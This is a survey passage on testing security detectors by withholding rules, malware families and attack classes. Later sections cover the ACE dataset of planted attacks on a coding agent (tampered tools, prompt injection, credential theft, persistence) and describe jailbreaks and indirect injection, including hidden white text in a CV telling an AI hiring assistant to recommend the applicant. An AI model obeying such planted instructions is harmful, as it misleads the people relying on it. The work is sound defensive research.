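Security companies have large collections of rules, and the alerts from these rules are a cheap source of training labels. An evaluator could withhold one rule, train a detector on the alerts from the others, and measure how many of the withheld rule's attacks the detector flags. Published tests of this kind seem to be very rare.

Lin, Guo and Chen (2024) come close to this design in *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model*. They trained a classifier on 30 million commands that users had typed on a cloud service, with labels from a commercial intrusion detection system. They then looked at commands from three weeks later that the classifier flagged and the commercial system did not. Of the 1,000 that the classifier scored highest, 94.9% were real intrusions. The figure was 56.9% for a method that scored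 each command by its similarity to the nearest known malicious one, so the classifier had probably learned more than a list of commands to match.

But many of these intrusions were close variants of ones that the commercial system caught. For example, it flagged a networking tool run with the options "-lvnp" but missed the same tool with "-ulp". It caught a disguised command launched from Java but missed a similar one launched from Python. Lin and colleagues did not deliberately withhold any signature, so the training data probably contained many close variants of the test cases. They also could not count the intrusions that both systems missed, so the recall on new intrusions is unknown.

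The absence of an alert is weak evidence that traffic is harmless. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) reports that Suricata, a widely used program that checks network traffic against rules, raised no alerts on 646 malicious connections in a recording of a 2011 botnet when run with current rules. The paper's explanation is that the maintainers had retired the relevant signatures, but nobody reran the test with the 2011 rules to confirm this. Anyone who labelled the recording with current rules would have marked all of the botnet's traffic as harmless. For the same reason, an evaluator who withholds a signature has to delete its examples from the training data, or the detector will learn from the missing alerts that those examples are harmless.

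### Systems that write detection rules

Researchers have more often withheld rules to test language models that write new rules. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, tested ADÉ, a system at the company Sublime Security that writes rules for catching malicious email. They removed one human-written rule at a time from ADÉ's knowledge base and gave ADÉ a single email that the rule would have caught. They then ran ADÉ's new rule and the human one on about 45,000 emails. The table gives four of the eleven comparisons and the totals, in which an email counts once for each rule that flags it.

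| Withheld rule | Human rule: malicious / harmless emails flagged | ADÉ's rule: malicious / harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 | 35 / 0 |
| Fake voicemail notification | 304 / 40 | 6 / 0 |
| Script hidden in an image inside an attached email | 276 / 0 | 239 / 0 |
| Impersonation of the company Coinbase | 33 / 2 | 116 / 16 |
| All eleven | 3,345 / 66 | 740 / 16 |

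About 98% of the emails flagged by ADÉ's rules were malicious, as were about 98% of those flagged by the human-written rules, but ADÉ's rules found only 22% as many malicious emails as the human-written ones. Bertiger and colleagues call the comparison "apples to oranges" because the people writing rules had worked from a large collection of emails and ADÉ had worked from a single email. Their summary score rewards precision and finding emails that no other rule catches, but it doesn't count the malicious emails a rule misses. ADÉ's voicemail rule, which found six emails, therefore scores higher (0.917) than the human-written rule, which found 304 (0.826).

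Removing one rule at a time also leaves related rules in place. Sublime has a separate rule for scripts hidden in images, and ADÉ searches the remaining rules for ones that deal with similar threats. This may be why ADÉ did so well on images inside attached emails.

In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) withheld many more rules but did not run the rules that their models wrote. They fine-tuned language models on rules in Sigma, a common format for searching computer logs, and tested them on 188 rules withheld from training. Each prompt included the withheld rule's description, log source, field names and some of the values to match, so it already contained much of the answer. A language model graded the output. Mistral, a small model, scored 4.61 out of 10 before fine-tuning and 8.17 after. The best model without fine-tuning scored 7.88, but it was also the grader. Davaslioglu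 and Kompella acknowledge that close variants of the test rules may have remained in the training data.

A grader cannot tell from reading a rule what it would catch. *RULEAUTOPILOT* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) ran every rule in Suricata. The system it describes, RuleAutoPilot, receives a recording of network traffic from a piece of malware and writes rules for it without access to expert rules. The researchers compared the connections flagged by its rules with those flagged by ET Open, a free collection of expert rules. Across 1,296 recordings from 192 malware families, the F1 was 0.54. This score measures agreement with the experts, so a rule that uses different but equally good evidence counts as wrong, and no rule can score higher than the expert one.

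To test whether the rules fitted only the recordings they came from, the researchers ran them on all the other recordings. On malware from the same family, RuleAutoPilot's rules had an F1 of 0.67 and the expert rules had 0.75. On other families, the scores were 0.06 and 0.16. Low scores are expected there, since a rule for one family should not match the others. The rules carried over to new samples of the same malware, which they could not have done by matching details unique to one recording.

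The language model might still have memorised expert rules from its training data. To check, Ur Rehman and colleagues separately scored the 1,116 recordings newer than that data. The F1 was 0.533, close to the overall figure, but these recordings make up 86% of the total, so the two figures could hardly differ much. The F1 for the other 180 recordings works out at about 0.58, between four and five points higher. Also, 266 of the 480 expert rules that the newer recordings triggered were old enough to have been in the model's training data.

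## Malware families withheld from detectors

A malware family is a group of malicious files that come from the same source code. Its developers keep changing the code to add functions and avoid detection. They also use packers, which compress or encrypt a program, so one version can produce many files that look different. A detector can still learn byte sequences that recur across the family, but a new family may not contain them, even if it steals passwords in the same way as a known one. Antivirus signatures have the same weakness, because a signature is specific to the malware it detects (Raff and Nicholas, 2020, *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*).

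Most family names in large datasets come from antivirus products. One product might label a file "Trojan.Win32.Andromeda.xyz" and another "Win32/Gamarue.1234", although Andromeda and Gamarue are the same family. Programs such as AVClass and ClarAVy find the family name in each label, replace known aliases with a single name, and combine the results across products. These programs often get the name wrong, so a family that researchers meant to withhold can remain in the training data under another name.

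### New families in EMBER2024

EMBER2024 is a public dataset of about 3.2 million files first submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus products. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none did in a scan at least 30 days later. They used the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing, with equal numbers of malicious and harmless files from each week.

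The test set contains 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from the training set. The researchers tested a detector built with LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on these files and all the harmless test files. Its precision-recall AUC, the area under a curve that shows precision at each level of recall, was 0.8992, compared with 0.9971 on the ordinary test set. Unlike ROC AUC, this metric depends on the share of malicious files, which differs greatly between the two sets.

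| Test set | Malicious files | Harmless files | Share malicious | Precision-recall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 303,000 | 303,000 | 50% | 0.9971 |
| New families | 2,709 | 303,000 | 0.9% | 0.8992 |
| Files that antivirus products first missed | 6,315 | 303,000 | 2.0% | 0.5722 |

If *π* is the share of malicious files, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

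On the ordinary test set, the detector caught 94.48% of the malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%, which gives a precision of 99%. If it caught the same share of the new families at the same threshold, its precision would be only 46%, because the 3,030 false alarms would outnumber the 2,559 correct detections. The score would therefore have fallen even if the detector had handled new families as well as old ones.

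Joyce and colleagues conclude that performance clearly degrades on new families, which may be true, but these two figures cannot show by how much. A fairer comparison would replace the 2,709 files with the same number from known families and keep the harmless files unchanged. The table does show that the new families were easier for the detector than the files that every antivirus product had first missed. The detector did much worse on the missed files, even though they make up a larger share of their test set, which should raise the score.

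### Code and behaviour

In *Early-Stage Malware Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Rhode, Burnap and Jones ran files in a virtual machine and recorded ten measurements every second, such as memory use and packets sent. They removed one group of malware from the training data, retrained their neural network and tested it on that group.

Some of the withheld groups were broad types, such as Trojans. When Trojans were withheld, the network caught 11% of them after one second and 70% after three. But Trojans made up about 60% of the malicious files, so removing them also left much less malware to learn from. For six narrower groups, recall after one second was between about 90% and 94%. At that point, however, the ordinary version of the detector wrongly flagged 33% of harmless files, and the researchers did not report false-positive rates for the retrained versions. The results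 after four seconds are more convincing because the ordinary detector's false-positive rate had fallen to 2%, with a recall of 86%. Recall on the six withheld groups then ranged from 78% to 91%.

Detection of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, also depended on the time of measurement. A network trained without any ransomware caught 94% of it after one second but 78% after nine. When half of the ransomware was included in training, the figures were 99.9% and 98%. Rhode and colleagues suggest that ransomware starts up much like other malware and only later behaves in ways that were absent from the first network's training data.

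In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (2023), Dambra, Han and colleagues compared code and behaviour on a much larger scale. They trained detectors on 100 files from each of 670 families and tested them on 18,000 files from 1,500 other families. The static features, which come from the file itself, included 13,000 short byte sequences. The dynamic features recorded what the program did when it ran, such as the files it opened and the processes it started.

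| Features | Recall, random split | Recall, unseen families | Split gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.957 | 0.815 | 0.142 |
| Dynamic | 0.892 | 0.898 | −0.006 |
| Both | 0.934 | 0.908 | 0.026 |

Static features were best on the random split and worst on unseen families. A developer who saw only the random split would have little reason to run files in a virtual machine, which is slower. The dynamic detector's recall did not fall on unseen families, although Dambra and colleagues describe a significant drop for both types of feature. Its accuracy fell from 0.929 to 0.898, but the second figure is the same as recall because the unseen set contains only malware.

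At least 20 antivirus products flagged each unseen file, so the files were not especially difficult to detect. Malware that few products flag could produce larger gaps.

### The number of training families

Dambra and colleagues also varied the number of training families from 70 to 670. On the random split, more families generally made the task slightly harder. On unseen families, accuracy rose with the number of training families for both static and dynamic features. The dynamic detector did worse than the static one when trained on few families, but overtook it when trained on enough of them. Many dynamic features, such as the name of a particular file, occur in only a few families, so a detector trained on few families can easily overfit. The larger sets of families probably also contained more files, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

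Another experiment used all 670 families but made their sizes very uneven, with a single file for 29% of them. The static detector's recall on the random split barely changed, at 0.960, but its recall on unseen families fell from 0.815 to 0.653. This training set also had only 4,821 malicious files to 16,611 harmless ones, whereas the even version had equal numbers. That imbalance may have made the detector more likely to classify a file as harmless.

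An average over many families can hide complete failures. *VOLTRON* (2025) reports an Android malware detector that caught 95.2% of files from unseen families, with a false-positive rate of 2.72%. It caught no files from 7 of the 54 test families. Four of the seven behave in ways that fall between harmless and malicious, so their labels may partly explain the failures.

Some tests withhold a family at first but train the detector on part of it before the final test. *HYDRA* (2026), another Android study, withholds one family at a time from the initial training, then uses half of that family's data to adapt the detector. The final test therefore uses new files from a family the detector has already seen.

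A detector that could at least recognise a file from a new family could pass it to an analyst. In *MOTIF*, Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) tested three programs that look for unusual files. The best had an F1 of 0.289 at finding families absent from training, and one found none. Dambra and colleagues had more encouraging results with a program that names a file's family. Its predictions were noticeably less certain for unseen families than for known ones.

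### Splits of adjustable difficulty

When detectors score above 99%, researchers need a very large test set to tell whether a new one is better. Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, proposed using family names to build harder splits. They took 184 common families with 10,000 files each and trained a separate detector for each family, using MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. Each detector was trained on 8,000 files from its family and 8,000 harmless ones. They then measured each detector's recall on every family and recorded the results in a table *M*, where *M*[*t*, *v*] is the recall on family *v* of the detector trained on family *t*.

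An algorithm then searches the table for ten training families and ten different test families:

1. Set a target recall *τ* of 0.9 for an easy split, 0.5 for a medium one or 0.25 for a hard one, and a tolerance *ε* of 0.05.
2. List every pair (*t*, *v*) for which *M*[*t*, *v*] is within *ε* of *τ*.
3. Draw a pair at random, and discard it if *t* is already a training family or *v* is already a test family.
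4. Also discard it if *t* misses the target on any test family chosen so far, or if any training family chosen so far misses the target on *v*. Otherwise, add both families to the split.
5. Repeat until there are ten of each. If 1,000 attempts are not enough, increase *ε* by 0.05 and continue.

Suppose a hard split already has A as a training family and B as a test family, and the algorithm draws the pair (C, D). A detector trained on C catches 24% of D, close to the target of 25%. But if it also catches 60% of B, the algorithm discards the pair, because training on C would make B too easy. Checking every combination keeps a split from mixing very easy families with impossible ones, which would make it hard to tell which detector is better.

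The researchers made ten splits at each level and tested four detectors on them.

| Split | Byte sequences | MalConv | MalConvGCT | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 91.1% | 93.3% | 99.6% |
| Easy | 79.5% | 85.9% | 83.4% | 99.1% |
| Medium | 66.1% | 63.8% | 61.5% | 90.8% |
| Hard | 58.5% | 44.7% | 33.5% | 72.8% |

XGBoost combines decision trees and uses expert-designed features, yet it also did worse on the splits defined as harder by MalConv's results, so the difficulty is not specific to MalConv. The new splits did change the ranking of the detectors. MalConvGCT, an extension of MalConv, beat the original on the ordinary split but lost to it on all three new ones. Patel and colleagues call these scores accuracy, but two of the hard scores are well below the 50% that guessing would achieve on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files, so the figures for the new splits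 may be recall.

Patel and colleagues also tried a simpler way to make a hard split. They trained MalConv on the ten families that had generalised worst, and it caught nearly 100% of the files from those families and almost none from the other 174. They think the ten families were so distinctive that the network learned each one separately and classified everything else as harmless. A random split of the same ten families would have made this detector look almost perfect. The harder split was useless as a benchmark, though, because detectors cannot be ranked when they all score close to zero.

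Training on the families that generalised best didn't work well either. A detector trained on the top five averaged about 70% recall, but recall varied greatly from one family to another. As the number of training families increased to 35, the average moved between 71% and 81% without rising steadily. Adding families may therefore help less when the most useful ones are already in the training set.

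### Families with several names

All these tests depend on family names, which are unreliable. *MOTIF* contains 3,095 files whose families security experts identified in published reports. The 454 families had 968 aliases, including 15 for the ransomware WannaCry. When a majority of antivirus products agreed on a name, it was correct 62.1% of the time, and AVClass was correct for 46.8% of the files. For 18.6% of the files, no product gave the right name, so no method of combining their answers could have found it.

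ClarAVy, which supplied the names in EMBER2024, does better, but its accuracy was only 64% on the MOTIF files and 57% on another collection (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025, *ClarAVy*). Names also change over time. When Dambra and colleagues obtained new antivirus reports 54 days after they finished collecting files, the family name had changed for 9.7% of the files.

If one family has two names, a split can put one name in training and the other in the test. This can happen often. *Beyond Labeling* (2019) found that files from one family, as identified by pattern-matching rules, had an average of 4.2 antivirus-derived names. To find aliases with different spellings, ClarAVy searches for names that nearly always appear together, but by default it includes only names found in more than 1,000 antivirus reports. It can therefore miss a rare family's aliases unless its existing list covers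 them. New families are usually rare, and the 75 in EMBER2024 average 36 files each.

About 16% of the malicious files in EMBER2024's training and test sets have no family name, and some of those in the training set could belong to the 75 supposedly new families. The researchers removed near-duplicates only within each week, so a test file could have a near-copy in the training set under another family name or none.

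A check for overlapping families can miss aliases. The image-based study *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) acknowledges that its first two datasets contain some of the same malware under different labels, so it adds a stricter test on a third collection. It reports that none of the test families are among its 453 training families. But two of the test families, Agensla and Androm, are also known as Agent Tesla and Andromeda, so a reliable check would have to search the training families for those names too.

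Correct names would not fully solve the problem, because malware authors copy one another's code. ClarAVy labelled 168 files in one collection as Zeus when experts had given them other names. Of these, 133 belonged to families such as Citadel and Gameover Zeus, which derive from Zeus's source code. A detector trained on Zeus and tested on Citadel has already been trained on some of Citadel's code, even though both names are correct. *MOTIF* counts a descendant as a separate family if it has significant new functions and later reports gave it a new name, but describes the boundary as often unclear.

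Such overlap usually makes a detector look better at handling new families than it is. Suppose that a share *q* of the withheld files have close relatives in training, that the detector catches those with probability *k*, and that it catches truly new files with probability *n*. The measured recall is then

*qk* + (1 − *q*)*n*.

If *q* is 0.3, *k* is 0.95 and *n* is 0.60, the measured recall is about 0.71, which is 11 points too high.

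Names can also be too broad. Antivirus products seem to use "NukeSped" for many kinds of malware linked to North Korea, and 47 files that ClarAVy gave this name came from 33 other families. One of the six narrower groups that Rhode and colleagues withheld was WisdomEyes. Joyce and colleagues list this name as a placeholder that Baidu's antivirus product uses when it cannot identify the family. Withholding such a name removes a mixture of files and may leave close relatives of each file in the training data.

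Evaluators can reduce these errors by using only names to which ClarAVy assigns high confidence. On the MOTIF files, about 90% of names with a confidence of at least 70% were correct. But files with high-confidence names are probably easier to detect than the rest, and selecting them for the test does not remove mislabelled relatives from the training set.

Comparing the code itself makes a split less dependent on family names. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) grouped files whose executable sections were identical and kept one from each group. This reduced BODMAS, a collection of 57,293 malicious files, to 11,562, so a split by name alone could have left many copies in both training and test. The method catches only exact matches in the executable sections, so a family whose code has changed even slightly can still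 end up in both.

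## Attack types withheld from intrusion detectors

An intrusion detector monitors network or computer activity for attacks, whereas a malware detector examines files. Most network detectors classify flows, which are records of an exchange between two machines, including figures such as its duration and the number of packets sent in each direction. Older systems compare traffic with signatures of known attacks and often miss newer ones. *Zero-day DDoS Attack Detection* (Boeder and Januchowski, 2022) cites a 2014 test by Holm in which the signature-based program Snort detected 17% of 183 attacks newer than its rules, or about 8% after allowing for false positives.

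Security researchers use the term "zero-day attack" for an attack that nobody has seen before. No labelled examples of such an attack can exist, so evaluators withhold a known attack class from training and test the detector on that class as a substitute.

### The zero-day detection rate

In *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) use the term "zero-day detection rate" for the recall on a withheld class. They measured it on UNSW-NB15, a collection of about 2.5 million flows from a simulated network with nine classes of attack, and on a second version that describes the same traffic with different features, based on the NetFlow format. They deleted addresses, ports and times from both versions because particular machines in the simulation had launched the attacks, and a detector could have learned to recognise them. They then withheld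 each attack class in turn when training a small neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

| Withheld class | Original features: neural network | Original features: random forest | NetFlow features: neural network | NetFlow features: random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 90.3% | 94.4% | 81.5% | 59.3% |
| Fuzzers | 20.1% | 14.8% | 76.2% | 51.3% |
| Generic | 95.9% | 59.1% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
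| Reconnaissance | 91.8% | 89.1% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Denial of service | 92.8% | 96.9% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Analysis | 84.4% | 81.4% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Backdoor | 99.0% | 99.6% | 97.3% | 99.5% |
| Shellcode | 97.2% | 90.8% | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Worms | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Average | 85.5% | 80.7% | 92.5% | 87.4% |

Both detectors caught most of the withheld attacks, but with the original features they missed at least 80% of Fuzzers, which send a program random input to make it fail. When Fuzzers were in the training data, the detection rate was about 70 percentage points higher. Using NetFlow features for the same traffic raised the neural network's detection rate on withheld Fuzzers from 20% to 76%. A low detection rate can therefore be due as much to the features as to the attack itself.

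Scores for the whole test set can hide such failures. The neural network that missed 80% of the Fuzzers was still 96.9% accurate, because most of the test flows were harmless. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* that the detection rate fell to zero on withheld attack families, yet the weighted F1 was above 0.998. Weighted F1 weights each class by its size, so the harmless traffic determined almost the whole score. AUC can also mislead. When they replayed 703,000 flows to imitate live traffic, the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.86, but the detector caught only 8% of the attacks at its fixed threshold.

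### Distance from the training classes

Sarhan and colleagues suggest that detectors miss a withheld class when its features are distributed differently from those of the training classes. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. For each withheld class, they averaged the distance between the training and test sets across all features.

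With the NetFlow features, Fuzzers and Exploits had the largest average distances, at about 0.9 and 1.0, and also the lowest detection rates. The explanation that more distant classes are harder to detect fits the original features less well. With those features, most classes had an average distance of about 0.2, Fuzzers and Exploits were at about 0.5, and Generic was at about 1.0, but the neural network caught 96% of Generic attacks and both detectors caught at least 90% of Exploits.

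The way they calculated the distance may be part of the problem. The test set contained every class, so the withheld class was only a share *p* of it. If the training and test sets are otherwise alike, the distance on a single feature is

*W*(training, test) = *p* × *W*(other traffic, withheld class).

A class that makes up 10% of the test set and lies at a distance of 2 from the other traffic scores 0.2, the same as one that makes up 50% and lies at a distance of 0.4. The measure therefore combines how unusual a class is with how common it is. Comparing the withheld class directly with the training attacks and with harmless traffic would be more informative, since a detector can catch a very unusual attack if it is unusual in the same direction as the known ones.

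### Near-copies among the classes

A high zero-day detection rate means little if the withheld attack closely resembles one in the training data. Boeder and Januchowski give an example from the 1998 DARPA data, an early collection of simulated attacks. The training set contains an attack called "back", which overloads a web server with requests whose addresses contain many slashes. The test set adds "Apache2", which does the same with requests that contain many headers. Boeder and Januchowski question whether detecting "Apache2" after training on "back" counts as zero-day detection.

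*Jev-IDS* (2026) tests detectors on NSL-KDD, a descendant of the DARPA data. It counts 300 of its 1,126 test attacks as novel because their specific types are absent from training, but the training data cover all of their broad categories, such as denial of service. *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026) used a stricter split that withheld an entire NSL-KDD category, probing attacks. One neural network had an AUC of 0.856 on them, even with synthetic attacks added to its training data.

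Boeder and Januchowski trained on older collections and tested on a newer one. A detector trained only on data from 1998 classified newer attacks poorly. But harmless traffic had also changed since 1998, so this result alone can't show that the new attacks were the problem. In later tests, they therefore added newer harmless traffic to the training data.

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) kept the network the same and withheld broad families of attack. He used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a popular collection of network flows, and removed duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. He set each detector's threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate and withheld six families one at a time. The table shows the share of attacks detected. The split by time used the first 70% of each family's flows for training and the rest for testing.

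| Detector | Random split | Split by time | Withheld families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 100.0% | 99.8% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 99.9% | Not tested | 22.8% |

The random forest and XGBoost were indistinguishable on the random split and nearly so on the split by time, but 36 points apart on withheld families. The random forest came close to the 80.7% that Sarhan and colleagues' random forest averaged with the original features. The other three detectors did much worse than Sarhan and colleagues' detectors, despite having thresholds that allowed more false positives. One possible reason is that the classes in UNSW-NB15 resemble one another more closely than Zaro's families do. Zaro's families also overlap, because he counts denial-of-service attacks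 from one machine and from many machines as two families. The scores might have been even lower without that overlap.

Zaro originally planned to use altered versions of known attacks in place of new ones, and included the withheld families only as a check. He changed features that an attacker can control, such as packet sizes and timing, by up to about a factor of two. Even under the most effective of these changes, the detectors caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the attacks. An altered attack still closely resembles the original, so this test is weak evidence of how well a detector would catch a family with very different features. Detectors trained only on harmless traffic did not close the gap on withheld families either.

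### "Zero-day" labels from a distance threshold

Other researchers define new attacks by a formula instead of withholding a known class. In *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System*, Hossain, Turja and colleagues (2026) describe a system that picks out unusual flows from two collections of traffic to and from internet-connected devices. It measures how far the unusual flows in one collection are from those in the other, then trains a program by rewarding correct decisions (reinforcement learning). For the evaluation, a flow counts as "zero-day" if its distance is at or above the 80th percentile. They report an accuracy of 99.07% on unseen data and a zero-day detection rate of 93.94%.

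About a fifth of the flows in any set lie above the set's 80th percentile, whether or not it contains a new attack. A familiar attack can get the label if it has an unusually large number of packets, while a new attack that resembles an old one does not. In one batch of about 10,000 supposedly rare flows, 57% came from a TCP flood, a long-established way to overload a server. The 93.94% therefore cannot be compared with the rates Sarhan and colleagues report, although both papers use the same name for the measure.

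Hossain and colleagues also found that the distances themselves performed badly, with AUCs between 0.499 and 0.505. They attribute this to the imbalance between attacks and harmless traffic, but imbalance does not push an AUC towards 0.5. The high final scores show that the program learned to reproduce most of the labels, much as a classifier can learn the keyword rule used to label its data. This could help find unusual traffic, but the scores cannot show that the program detects new kinds of attack.

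Hossain and colleagues say they kept some attack classes for testing only, which would allow a proper test, but they give no detection rates for those classes. They also chose the system's settings with a score that gave 60% of the weight to accuracy on the unseen data, so the 99.07% is partly a result of choosing settings that suited the test.

### Attacks on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, reading files and using other software. An attacker can tamper with one of its tools or hide instructions in a document it reads. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ACE, a dataset for testing detectors of such attacks. It contains 4,047 sessions, each run in its own isolated environment, in which the model Claude Haiku 4.5 worked inside the program Claude Code.

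For each session, the researchers saved the system calls, the descriptions of the agent's tools and a transcript of its work. System calls are requests from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact another machine. A tampered tool may return a normal answer while secretly copying a password file. The theft then appears in the system calls but not in the transcript.

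King and colleagues labelled a session malicious only if they had planted an attack and a predicate confirmed its effect. For credential theft, the predicate might require that a program opened the credentials file and then sent data to the attacker's address. This gave 1,358 malicious sessions. The negatives were 1,225 sessions without an attack, 1,002 in which the agent never used the tampered material, and 66 with attacks that cannot be seen in either record. They left out the remaining 396 sessions, in which the agent used the tampered material but the predicate did not match.

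The labels therefore describe what happened in a session, which may not be what the attacker intended. When King and colleagues counted the 396 omitted sessions as malicious, the AUCs on withheld families changed by at most 0.045. When they also counted the sessions with unused attacks as malicious, the AUCs fell 0.08 to 0.18 below their original values. The larger drop makes sense because a tampered tool that never runs leaves little or nothing to detect.

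### Random folds and withheld families

King and colleagues divided the sessions in two ways. The first split had five random folds with the same mix of attacks in each. The second had seven folds, each withholding one attack family, such as credential theft or attacks that exhaust the computer's resources.

When they withheld a family of attacks, they also withheld the harmless sessions from the same hosts, meaning the tool servers or built-in tools those attacks had used. Otherwise, if the harmless test sessions came from familiar hosts and the attacks from unfamiliar ones, a detector could score well by recognising the hosts. With harmless sessions from the same hosts in the test, the detector has to tell normal use of a tool from an attack on it.

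The table gives the AUCs for some of the detectors. TabPFN is a pretrained model for tabular data that uses the training sessions as examples without further fitting. Qwen3-235B is a language model that received 14 labelled sessions in its prompt. The researchers fine-tuned the two smaller language models on the training sessions. "Both" means system calls and application records.

| Detector | Evidence | Random folds | Withheld families | Split gap |
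|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falco (standard security rules) | System calls | 0.565 | 0.572 | −0.007 |
| XGBoost | Both | 0.988 | 0.850 | 0.138 |
| TabPFN | Both | 0.986 | 0.874 | 0.112 |
| Qwen3-235B | Both | 0.847 | 0.829 | 0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Both | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Both | 0.984 | 0.791 | 0.193 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | System calls | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.055 |

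Llama did slightly better with both kinds of evidence on the random folds, but much better with system calls alone on withheld families. A developer who relied on the random folds would probably have chosen the version that did worse on withheld families.

Falco has almost no gap because it does little better than chance under either design. At least one of its rules fired in every session, harmless or malicious. The rules treat events such as starting a command shell or writing a hidden temporary file as suspicious, and Claude Code does these things in normal use. Qwen3-235B also has a small gap, but its prompt described many types of attack, including some in the withheld family, so only the labelled examples of that family were missing.

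The averages hide large differences between attack families. A version of the language model BERT trained on summaries of the system calls had an AUC of 0.606 when King and colleagues withheld prompt injection, and 0.997 when they withheld persistence attacks, which try to affect later sessions or corrupt logs. The persistence result is based on only 35 malicious sessions.

### Counts instead of names

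XGBoost and TabPFN used 86 numerical features, such as the number of programs started, files opened and external addresses contacted. None records a file name or machine address. The researchers had built the attacks with invented credentials and network addresses reserved for testing, and the predicates looked for some of those names. A detector that could read them might learn to recognise the test materials. Withholding a family would not reliably expose this shortcut, because attacks in other families can use the same materials.

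Even with event counts as features, a detector could still learn part of a labelling rule. Some predicates require a minimum count, such as three program starts, and the number of program starts is one of the features.

The fine-tuned Llama model did receive names, because the summaries of system calls it was given listed the addresses contacted and the paths of temporary files. King and colleagues replaced most of these with placeholders and tested the model again on withheld families. Its AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.620 when they changed only the test data, and was 0.759 when they also retrained it on the changed summaries. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.750 using only numerical features from the system calls.

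On this evidence, Llama's advantage over XGBoost depended almost entirely on the names. Some of those names may be useful outside ACE, since a connection's destination can be real evidence of an attack. But the experiment cannot separate useful names from names that work only because of how the researchers built the attacks.

### The temporary-path shortcut

Every ACE session ran in Claude Code, so King and colleagues also tested whether the detectors worked with a different agent. They recorded 592 sessions, covering five of the seven attack families, with another model, Devstral 2, in a small Python program of their own. For each of these families, they trained or prompted a detector with ACE sessions from that family and tested it on sessions from the same family in the new program.

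| Detector | Command injection | Credential theft | Planted write instructions | Resource exhaustion | Persistence | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.941 | 0.718 | 0.995 | 0.806 | 0.750 | 0.842 |
| TabPFN | 0.487 | 0.418 | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.535 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-80B | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, system calls only | 1.000 | 0.605 | 0.879 | 0.961 | 0.801 | 0.849 |

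TabPFN had the highest AUC of the numerical detectors on withheld families, at 0.874, but averaged only 0.662 here. On credential theft, it ranked attacks below harmless sessions more often than above them.

King and colleagues looked for the cause using permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values at a time and measures how much the score changes. They traced TabPFN's failure on the family where it did worst to a count of the different file paths that began with "/tmp", the usual folder for temporary files. Claude Code routinely stores its own files there, so the count was above zero in every ACE session. The Python program keeps its tools' results in memory, and the count was zero in 57% of the new sessions.

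Withholding attack families had not exposed this dependence on the number of temporary files. Claude Code wrote them whichever family was missing, so the count stayed in its usual range in both the training and test sets. Keeping file names from the detector did not help either, because the count still depends on the agent's software.

King and colleagues think XGBoost did better because decision trees can leave out a feature, whereas TabPFN uses all of them together. The explanation is plausible, but they do not report testing TabPFN without the count. The fall from 0.874 to 0.662 also doesn't isolate the effect of changing the software, because TabPFN had examples of only one attack family at a time in the transfer test.

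A deployed detector could encounter a new attack and new agent software at the same time. The family folds change only the attack, and the transfer test changes only the software. Testing both changes together would require withholding an attack family from the ACE training sessions and then testing the detector on that family in the Python program.

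## Malicious-prompt classifiers tested on unseen datasets and attack categories

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get around this training, for example by asking the model to play a character who has no rules. A prompt injection tries to replace the instructions the model is supposed to follow. An indirect injection does this through material the model processes during a task, such as an email or a web page. In *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, Narendra (2026) gives the example of a job applicant who adds white text on a white background to a CV, telling an AI hiring assistant to recommend them. A person would not see the text, but a language model would process it like any other line.

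Many companies put a classifier in front of the model to catch malicious prompts. Some use small text classifiers, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Others use a second language model, such as LlamaGuard, that writes out a verdict and in some cases can apply a written policy. A linear probe takes less compute than either. It is a linear classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, and researchers also use it to look for signs of deception. The model already computes these activations when it processes a prompt, so the probe adds very little computation.

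### Three ways to divide 18 datasets

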